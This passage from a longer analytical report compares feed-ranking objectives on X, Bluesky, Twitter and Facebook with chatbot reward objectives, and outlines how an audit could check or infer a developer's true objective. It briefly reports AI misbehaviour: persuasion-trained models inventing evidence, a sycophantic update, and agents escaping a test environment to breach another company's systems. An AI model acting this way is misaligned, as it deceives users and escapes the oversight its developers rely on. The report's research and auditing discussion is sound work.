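Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains, a model estimates the chance that a particular user will like a post, reply to it, and so on. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

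X, formerly Twitter, scores a post by predicting the chance that the user will take each of various actions, multiplying each chance by a weight, and adding the results. This weighted sum has the same form as the weighted rewards that developers use to train chatbots. X published its current weights in 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the published code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link 20. X makes about sixty of these predictions for each of a few thousand candidate posts, adjusts the totals for variety and other things, and shows the user 35 posts. Because the weights multiply predicted chances, and replies are much rarer than likes, the weights don't mean that one reply counts as much as ten likes.

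Suppose only likes and replies count, and the content rules permit all five posts below. The predicted chances are invented. The first set of weights is X's, and the second swaps the weights for likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Like 0.5, reply 5 | Like 5, reply 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician mocks the other party | 4% | 12% | 0.62 (1st) | 0.26 (5th) |
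| "Which famous film is overrated?" | 8% | 8% | 0.44 (2nd) | 0.44 (4th) |
| A friend's wedding photo | 30% | 4% | 0.35 (3rd) | 1.52 (1st) |
| A local report on a bus strike | 10% | 4% | 0.25 (4th) | 0.52 (3rd) |
| A joke about cats | 24% | 2% | 0.22 (5th) | 1.21 (2nd) |

Someone who reads only the first two posts will see the politician and the film question in one feed, and the wedding and the cat joke in the other. A moderator who checks both feeds for violations will find none.

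Smaller changes can also alter the ranking. X now adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other. If that is true of the wedding photo, its score under X's weights rises from 0.35 to 0.5 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.04 = 0.95, which moves it from third place to first.

### Three objectives on Bluesky

The most direct comparison of objectives, published in *Nature* in May 2026, took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues recruited 2,000 US users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They randomly assigned each participant one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, one feed ranked posts by predicted engagement,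 one showed the newest posts first, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% increase would make almost two in five posts in the engagement feed political.

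Users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than users of the chronological feed did. They were also worse at judging how acceptable other people found toxic posts. They underestimated their network's tolerance of toxicity, which the researchers hadn't expected. Brady suggests that these users saw the fights under toxic posts and took them as a sign of disapproval.

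The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and much less outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged the acceptability of toxic posts more accurately. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so a company that tracked only those actions would have seen little difference between the feeds.

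The two university descriptions of the diversified feed disagree about how it worked. Northwestern's announcement says that it lowered the probability of toxic posts and raised that of constructive dialogue. Kellogg Insight reports that it only downranked the accounts that engagement ranking usually favors, and quotes Brady as saying that the team made no decision about content. If Northwestern's description is right, the drop in toxicity was partly built into the feed. The result is more interesting if Kellogg's is right, because it means that a small number of accounts supply much of the toxicity. The comparison between the engagement and chronological feeds doesn't depend on which description is correct. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the effects might be different on a larger platform or over a longer period.

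Ranking by an alternative objective can also introduce errors. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of a simulated feed with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content that favored their own side. A "bridging" algorithm, meant to favor posts that appeal across political divides, reduced the amount of this content but led people to underestimate how normal some of it was.

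### Clicks and stated preferences

Engagement ranking is based on the assumption that people want more of whatever they react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

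The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Readers said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A developer would therefore choose the algorithm if they judged the two feeds by time spent, but chronological order if they judged the feeds' political tweets by what users said they wanted.

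Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see. As in the five-post example, the available posts were fixed and only the ranking rule changed. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed showed less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. Reading this feed instead of Twitter's didn't significantly change how readers felt about the two parties. So people who choose their own political posts may choose the ones that attack their opponents.

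The choice of tweets may have been unusually limited, since about half of the twenty had been selected for engagement and few from the other side may have been polite. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side than the other feeds did. The results are exploratory because nobody used either of these feeds.

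*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X users' feeds with their broader values. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 715 users completed a survey covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same values. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them.

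Replies are a likely explanation. People mostly liked posts they agreed with but often replied to posts they objected to. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on the feed. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

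The study only observed people's feeds, so it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for that explanation when he wrote on his own account that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that giving it a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (The published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.) Bier gave no data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If he is right, X greatly changed its users' feeds without changing its rules about what people may post.

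Feeds can also be ranked by values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users weighted the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from those ranked by engagement. Epstein warns that such feeds could become echo chambers, as the feed built from stated preferences might.

### Do different rankings change political opinions?

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing different posts changes people's minds. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already had, so the study separately tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

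Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

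An index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization (how much people favor their own party over the other) changed.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. This half of the study had more than three times as many participants as the other, enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12.

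Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Even in chronological order, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it helped them find. The two groups may also have differed to begin with. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves, and such people might react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but personality might still explain part of it.

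The experiment compares X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, so it provides little evidence about which objective produced the shift. The algorithm adds posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, which changes the pool of posts as well as their order. It showed people about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 3% more liberal ones, and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. Engagement ranking or the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, might explain these differences. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found the algorithm favoring right-wing content as early as 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his ownership is less likely to explain the whole shift.

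In 2020, academics working with Meta ran a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people given a chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

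Several explanations could reconcile this result with the shift on X. The simplest is that Meta's experiment turned the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. Under this explanation, the two studies agree, and nobody has yet tested what happens when Facebook users turn the algorithm on for the first time. The changes in content might also have offset one another, since the chronological feed was better in some respects and worse in others.

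A third explanation is that Facebook's algorithm was unusual during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points to emergency changes that Facebook made after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the experiment compared with a chronological one. This matters a great deal for the study's findings on misinformation, but it is less clear that it would hide an effect on general political attitudes.

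None of these explanations fits all of Meta's results equally well. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarizes two companion experiments. One reduced reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes. If people's views persist because they keep seeing posts from accounts they follow, showing them fewer like-minded posts should have had some effect. Perhaps a few months of moderately different posts rarely change the views of adults who already follow politics.

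The largest test of alternative rankings found small effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Two of these only reordered posts and comments. One favored qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also pushed down insults and moral outrage. The remaining three added or replaced posts.

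The five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would offset about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced the broader polarization index by 0.042 standard deviations. The ranking that only promoted constructive posts had no statistically significant effect, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

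The polarization result is less certain than it first appears because the study had ten main outcomes, all specified in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result at the 5% level would still be 40%. However, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and another team's ten-day experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The five rankings had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

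The alternative rankings reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, as one would expect if those platforms' own rankings were good at keeping people there. Surprisingly, they increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day. Either X wasn't trying to maximize time on desktop computers or it wasn't doing so very well. An outsider who saw only X's feed would have had trouble telling which was true.

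### How far do the results apply to chatbots?

Some chatbots work almost exactly like a feed. Chai used a reward model to pick one of four candidate replies, so changing that model was equivalent to reordering four posts.

A feed ranks posts that people have already written, but training a chatbot on a new objective changes what it writes. For example, the models that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade jurors invented evidence. The feed experiments may therefore underestimate how far an objective can change a chatbot's behavior. A chatbot's ability to write new text could also be useful, because it can make a polite argument for the other side even if nobody has posted one.

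Feed experiments also don't measure how the people who write posts would react to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted one, because politicians, journalists and other prominent users would adapt their posts to it. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives these prominent users no reason to adapt. A chatbot writes its own responses, and training changes how it writes before any user sees it. An A/B test of two trained chatbots therefore includes the change in writing, but it would still miss effects that spread from one user to another.

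A chatbot has no real equivalent of a chronological feed, because someone has to decide how to train every version. Researchers can compare a chatbot only with an earlier version or with one trained for something else. The Bluesky experiment, which assigned people to competing objectives, is therefore a better model for a test of assistants A and B than the on-and-off experiments at X and Meta. The asymmetry at X is still a warning that some effects of an update could persist after the developer withdraws it, because the chatbot may remember earlier conversations or users may have formed new habits.

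The specific findings about politics are the least likely to carry over to chatbots. People use a feed to judge what others think, and engagement ranking gives them an unrepresentative sample. A private conversation with a chatbot offers no such sample, though the chatbot may misinform people in other ways. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on well-being, but this should give B's developer little reassurance, because reading strangers' posts is very different from a lonely user's nightly conversations with B. Only trials with chatbot users can measure the effects of those conversations.

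The problem with stated preferences is more likely to carry over, and it affects A. Twitter users wanted political tweets that were kinder to their own side and no kinder to the other, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated more sycophantic conversations higher. A's users might likewise report that agreeable advice was useful. Asking them after four weeks helps when the advice has visible results, such as whether a landlord returns a deposit. It helps much less when a user asks who was right in a family quarrel, because the user may never learn that the answer was wrong.

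## What would an audit of the objective have to examine?

The researchers who ran the feed experiments knew each feed's objective because they had written it. To learn a commercial chatbot's objective, outsiders need the company's own records. An objective audit is an examination of what a developer optimizes for, using evidence from training and release decisions. That evidence comes in at least seven forms, and different teams usually hold them:

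| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code and weights | Which signals counted in training, and with what weights | What a learned signal actually rewards |
| Reward models | Which of two replies scores higher | Whether the higher-scoring reply helps the user |
| Preference data and instructions to raters | Which answers raters compared and which they chose | How a reward model scores replies unlike those |
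| Training mixtures | How much practice the model got with each task and signal | What the model learned from that practice |
| A/B test dashboards | What the company measured, and how each candidate scored | How much each number counted in the decision |
| Release decisions | Which candidate won, and the reasons people recorded | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Staff targets | What the company wants its employees to increase | Whether a target influenced a particular model |

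Gaps in these records can also be informative, because a company can't deliberately select for something nobody measured. If a dashboard showed return rates but had no measure of usefulness, a release decision based on that dashboard couldn't have deliberately favored usefulness.

### Why the reward code isn't enough

An auditor needs samples of the reward scores as well as their weights, because a signal's influence also depends on how much its score varies. Suppose the code gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and predicted return visits a weight of 0.1. If the helpfulness score typically varies by 0.5 between replies and the return score by 5, a typical difference in helpfulness changes the total reward by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a typical difference in the return score changes it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The return signal then has slightly more influence despite its smaller weight. The auditor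 also has to check whether the training program rescales the scores and what mixture of conversations it trains on. If the return signal applies only to casual conversations, the developer can increase its influence by adding more of them, without changing any weight.

Many signals come from reward models, and the code that calls a reward model doesn't show which responses it scores highly. The training data may not show this either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues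 then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference between the two families appeared again. Scores for single words are weak evidence about long conversations, but they show that an auditor has to test the finished reward model.

Such tests often reveal preferences that nobody wrote into the code. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 popular reward models under controlled changes and found that weaknesses varied widely between them, so an auditor can't assume that one company's reward model behaves like another's.

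Preference data can help explain these scores, but the instructions to raters may be a misleading guide to what the data contains. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets whose raters were all told to start conversations about values. In one dataset, the candidate answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In the other, they differed in content, such as whether they discussed the environment. Raters can only express preferences about differences they see, so the two datasets recorded preferences about different things despite the shared instruction.

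The votes can also be surprising. On LMArena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, after accounting for length. Raters in another dataset preferred refusals when the request was violent or illegal. In a third, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. These are correlations, so the raters may have been reacting to something else in the answers. The features that Movva and colleagues could describe in words captured only about two-thirds of what a reward model could learn from the same data.

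### Selection without a reward signal

A complete account of training would still leave out how the company chose which model to release. If the next-day return rates of ten candidates vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, always releasing the best gains about 1.5 points. That figure comes from the formula for the average of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

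E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the distribution's density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. For n = 10, the result is 1.54. A company that selects this way could truthfully say that it doesn't train on retention.

A real A/B test measures return rates with some error, which reduces the gain only slightly. If 60% of users return and each candidate gets 10,000 users, the sampling error is about 0.49 points. The expected gain falls from 1.54 points to 1.54 ÷ √(1 + 0.49²), or about 1.4 points.

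Selection also changes anything correlated with the return rate. If return rates and well-being are jointly normal across candidates with correlation ρ, the winner's well-being will differ from the average by 1.54ρ standard deviations. A correlation of −0.3 would lower it by 0.46 of a standard deviation, again without any change to training. The size of this loss depends on how much candidates differ in well-being, which the company may never have measured.

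To detect this kind of selection, an auditor needs the results for the candidates that the company rejected. If return rates played no part in the decision and were unrelated to the qualities that did, the released model would have the highest return rate among ten candidates in about one launch out of ten. The chance of this happening in at least three of five launches would be less than 1%. But if useful models also bring people back, a company could produce the same pattern by selecting only for usefulness. The most informative launches are therefore those in which the candidate with the highest return rate wasn't the most useful one.

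### Reward Reports and behavior specifications

Before ChatGPT existed, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed documenting a system's objectives in a report that developers would update throughout the system's life. The report's six parts cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people and institutions involved, the engineering, the evaluations, and plans for maintenance.

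Two of their questions are especially relevant. First, developers should list every metric in the reward, and any metric they used to tune the system but left out of the reward. An honest answer would reveal whether a company selects for retention without training on it. Second, developers should explain how they scaled and combined the reward terms, which would reveal any term with a small weight but a large influence. A changelog records what the developers changed and why, so a reader can see whether the objective has drifted.

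Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on an example reward report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022. Their questions included whether Meta judged the chatbot by conversation length or by the ratio of negative to positive feedback. They also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented reward reports as a complement to datasheets, which describe data, and model cards, which describe models.

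The Reward Reports proposal seems to have remained mostly an academic project. Its team organized a workshop to produce more examples and refine the template, and advertised on its website for interns to help, but no major chatbot developer appears to publish Reward Reports for its current models. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, wrote that because private corporations run many of the most influential systems with little regulation, "the burden of documentation falls on the public". The public can document a chatbot's behavior but can't supply its reward weights or launch metrics.

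Developers' ordinary disclosures leave much of this out. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores AI companies' openness, gave OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquired the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had described the sources only in general terms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 did disclose that a sycophancy score had served as a reward signal.

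Some companies publish specifications of how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Agreement with the Model Spec is only one of several things OpenAI considers when defining reward signals. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update that flattered users. A specification can therefore be a sincere statement of intent without showing what training rewarded most.

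Auditors can still use specifications to make testable predictions. If a specification discourages flattery, the company's reward models should together score a candid reply above a flattering one. If they don't, the auditor has found a conflict between the specification and training, whatever the company intended.

### An audit of assistants A and B

Suppose an auditor has full access to the developers of A and B, both of whom say that they "optimize for usefulness".

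The auditor first asks each company for a statement of its objective that is precise enough to test. The statement should specify the measure, the period, the users it covers, the other signals and their weights, and the metrics that decide a launch. B's developer might honestly answer that it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and the auditor would then know what to look for.

The next task is to follow the stated measure through the code to the data. A's developer says that it surveys users after four weeks. But if the survey appears inside the app, only people who are still using the app will see it. If the code also counts a missing survey as zero, the average reward for a reply is

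reward = (chance of still using the app) × (average usefulness report)

Suppose one reply has a usefulness of 0.9, and 30% of the people who get it are still using the app four weeks later, so it scores 0.27. Another has a usefulness of 0.6 and keeps 60% of its users, so it scores 0.36. A's training would favor the less useful reply, even though the company's statement was sincere and every survey answer was accurate. Sending the survey by email, or leaving missing answers out of the average, would reduce the problem, but the people who answer may still differ from those who don't.

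The auditor can then test the reward models with matched pairs, which are two versions of a reply that differ in one respect. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check explanations of a reward model's preferences. The behavior named in the explanation is added to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and removed from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 38% to 48% for models trained on the test results. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but an auditor who read a few high-scoring replies and guessed why they scored well would probably often be wrong.

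The auditor could make two versions of each of 400 replies and score them with both A's and B's reward models. One version would end with an invitation to come back the next day, and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length, since reward models may favor longer answers. If the score differences between versions have a standard deviation of 1, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.14. B's reward model should favor the invitation. If A's does too, the auditor should check which users account for the difference, because an invitation to return may be good for a student with an exam next week and bad for a lonely person.

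The reward models' scores don't show what an assistant will learn from them in combination. To find out, the auditor can retrain a small model several times, changing only the weight given to each reward model. *HERALD* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by searching documents, provides a template. It compares two training runs with the same starting model, random seed, question order and code, but only one run's reward included an additional penalty. All 192 records from before the first update matched exactly apart from the reward, and both runs ended after 912 updates and about five million tokens. Any later difference is therefore hard to attribute to anything but the penalty.

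The auditor of B could set the weight on return visits to zero, the company's value and twice that value, and run each setting with four random seeds. If the models invite users back more often as the weight rises, the return signal is causing the behavior, at least in a small model. A larger model might respond less strongly, as happened with sycophancy in one of the experiments on preference training. If the behavior doesn't change, the cause may be another signal, the data or the choice of candidates.

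Finally, the auditor compares past releases with the stated target. Each choice between candidates reveals something about how the company values its metrics. In Meta's heart experiment, the middle candidate gained 9.7% in hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness, while the most heart-weighted one gained 28% and lost 16%. Suppose a company released the middle one, and let k be the percentage points of helpfulness it would give up for one more point of hearts. Preferring the middle candidate to the one with no weight on hearts implies that

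9.7k > 4, so k > 0.41

Preferring it to the most heart-weighted candidate implies that

9.7k − 4 > 28k − 16, so k < 0.66

The company would thus have valued a point of hearts at roughly half a point of helpfulness, whether or not anyone had written this down. The calculation assumes that only these two metrics mattered and that each point was worth the same. In practice, an auditor would want to examine many launches, along with the emails and meeting notes that explain them. If A's developer repeatedly chose candidates with better return rates and worse usefulness reports, its stated target would be hard to believe.

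### Real, acceptable or harmful?

An auditor might have to determine whether the stated objective is the real one, whether it is acceptable, or whether it causes harm. These questions need different evidence, and answering one doesn't settle the others. If B's developer announced that it maximizes next-day returns, an audit could confirm this without showing that the target is acceptable or harmless. A's developer could pursue a target that almost everyone approves of and still harm people in ways its survey misses.

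The steps above are mainly designed to check the company's records to see whether the stated objective is real. To find out whether the objective causes harm, researchers have to measure what happens to users. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in well-being between two randomly assigned groups would take about 1,570 people in each, and more if some drop out.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a similar contrast in simulated audits. When auditors estimated how differently small classification models treated two groups of people, more data and computing power helped them more than access to the models' internals. When they tried to detect whether a developer had substituted a false response, auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than guessing, however much data they had. Auditing a chatbot's objective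 is a different task, but the comparison suggests that auditors should ask for user data to study harm and for internal access to check a company's statements.

Judging whether an objective is acceptable requires a standard, and the auditor is a poor choice to write it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) separates auditing from standard-setting and would let auditors judge a company by its own policies, applicable law or industry best practice. But a company can adopt a policy so vague that it always complies, and the paper acknowledges that verifying trivial claims has limited value. Industry practice offers little protection if every competitor selects for return visits. Law has more legitimacy, but a ban on one metric, such as time spent, could easily leave companies free to use a substitute, such as return visits.

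Gilbert and colleagues argue that choosing what to optimize "amounts to a political decision" because it distributes risks among people who had no part in it. That is a good reason for elected governments to set at least the minimum standard, with advice from users and researchers. The standard could require a company to measure some outcome for users and to justify any release that raised engagement while worsening that outcome. This would give an auditor something definite to check without prescribing an objective, so it would allow both A's target and B's. Somebody would still have to choose the outcome, however, and a poor choice would repeat the problem with A's survey.

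### Staff, computing and access

No published audit has followed all these steps, so the cost figures below are rough guesses. They assume one chatbot and a cooperative company, and the computing figures assume models with about eight billion parameters.

| Step | Staff and time | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a precise statement of the target | 2 people, 1–2 weeks | None | Interviews with executives and product staff |
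| Trace it through code and data | 3–4 people, 4–8 weeks | Little | Training code, settings, survey records, samples of data |
| Score matched pairs | 1–2 people, 1–2 weeks | Less than a day on one graphics processor | Permission to query the reward models |
| Retrain a small model with different weights | 2–3 people, 4–6 weeks | 12 runs, each taking a day on eight processors | Reward models, training code and prompts |
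| Compare releases with the target | 2 people, 3–4 weeks | None | Results for every tested candidate, launch documents, interviews |

In total, the work would take one person about 30 to 65 weeks, or six to thirteen weeks for a team of five. The retraining would use about 2,300 processor-hours, or around $7,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Staff time and access would therefore be much harder to obtain than computing.

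Published assessments range from far smaller than this to somewhat larger. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. At the other end, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, about 100 person-weeks. One of their four subjects is whether training encourages models to subvert human control, which concerns what training rewards but doesn't cover engagement or sales.

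*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations by Transluce, a research organization. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names two more participants and describes the assessments overall as covering model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That description does not seem to include launch metrics or growth targets.

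Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and the second comes closest to what an audit of the objective would need. An audit at this level takes at least several months and gives auditors samples of training logs, part of the training data, records of decisions, and interviews with staff, including product teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected such audits to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in the necessary procedures. These audits can detect carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but they are less likely to detect deliberate deception, which raises the question of how anyone could verify that the records are complete.

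Recent experience suggests that access will be the main obstacle. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent a definitive finding. An audit of the objective would need some of a company's most commercially sensitive records, including its reward weights and rejected candidates. An auditor who can't get them could still try to infer the objective from the trained model.

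## Can the objective be inferred from a trained model or its training record?

Researchers can infer part of it, and they get further when a developer shares more of the training record. From outputs alone, they can estimate which qualities training rewarded. With the preference data, they can sometimes find the examples that taught a model a particular behavior. Current methods start from four kinds of access:

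| What the researcher has | What the methods produce |
|---|---|
| Outputs from the model and from its version before reward training | A range of rewards that would explain the difference |
| A way to question the model, or its internals | Guesses, in words, about unusual behavior |
| Saved versions from throughout training, with reward scores | A short list of weighted objectives in words |
| The preference data or the reward model | The answers that training favors, and sometimes the examples responsible |

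### Outputs from before and after training

One model's answers don't show what its training changed, so Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compare two versions. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and one from a baseline, the version before reward training. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …

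Here o is an answer, each φ is a number that a language model computes from the text, and each θ is an unknown weight. The trained model's answer, o⁺, should usually earn more than the baseline's, o⁻:

P(o⁺ is preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

The constant α sets how reliably the answer with the higher reward wins. Many sets of weights can fit the same pairs, which is the identifiability problem again. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produces only one set. Bou and colleagues use a Bayesian version. They begin with a wide spread of possible weights, shift probability toward those that fit the pairs, and report the spread that remains.

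Suppose the only feature is whether a reply invites the user to come back. Assistant B does this in 70% of its replies, and its baseline does it in 40%. Among 1,000 pairs, about 420 will have an invitation only in B's reply and 120 only in the baseline's. With α set to 1, the best-fitting weight is ln(420 ÷ 120), or about 1.25, with a plausible range of 1.05 to 1.46. With only 100 pairs, the range would be 0.6 to 1.9.

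Bou and colleagues tested seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to continue prompts without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward, so they knew the objective they were trying to infer. The reward inferred for the largest model ranked the trained version's answer above the baseline's in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the figure was 75.2%. On a second task, helpfulness, the figures were 72.9% and 72.5%, respectively.

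They also retrained the baseline of the smaller Llama model on the inferred reward, which is a harder test because training exploits any error in the reward. They had split the evidence into five rounds. With the reward inferred from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote sensible text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

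The remaining uncertainty can also help flag unusual answers. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, high uncertainty identified the affected answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier alone scored 0.55 to 0.58, close to guessing. Uncertainty also rose with an answer's distance from the training examples, with a correlation of 0.989. This correlation is partly a result of the method, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows with the size of its features.

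A narrow spread doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the 1-billion-parameter model, five rounds produced a much narrower spread than one round, but accuracy was lower, at 75.2% versus 76.0%. The calculation also treats the weights as independent of one another, so it misses one kind of ambiguity. Suppose every reply that invites the user back is also warm in tone. The pairs then determine only the sum of the two weights, so the developer could be rewarding either quality. With 1,000 pairs and a starting standard deviation of 1, the method would give each weight a value of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, when the correct standard deviation is about 0.7. More pairs would shrink the reported standard deviation further but wouldn't help separate the two qualities.

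The method also treats each reply as a complete event, so it cannot represent what a user does the next day. For B, it could at best recover the features of replies that tend to bring users back.

Someone who can also read the probabilities that both versions give to each reply can calculate a reward directly. Developers often train a model to raise its reward while limiting how far it moves from an earlier version, π₀. If training reaches the best possible result, π, then

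r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

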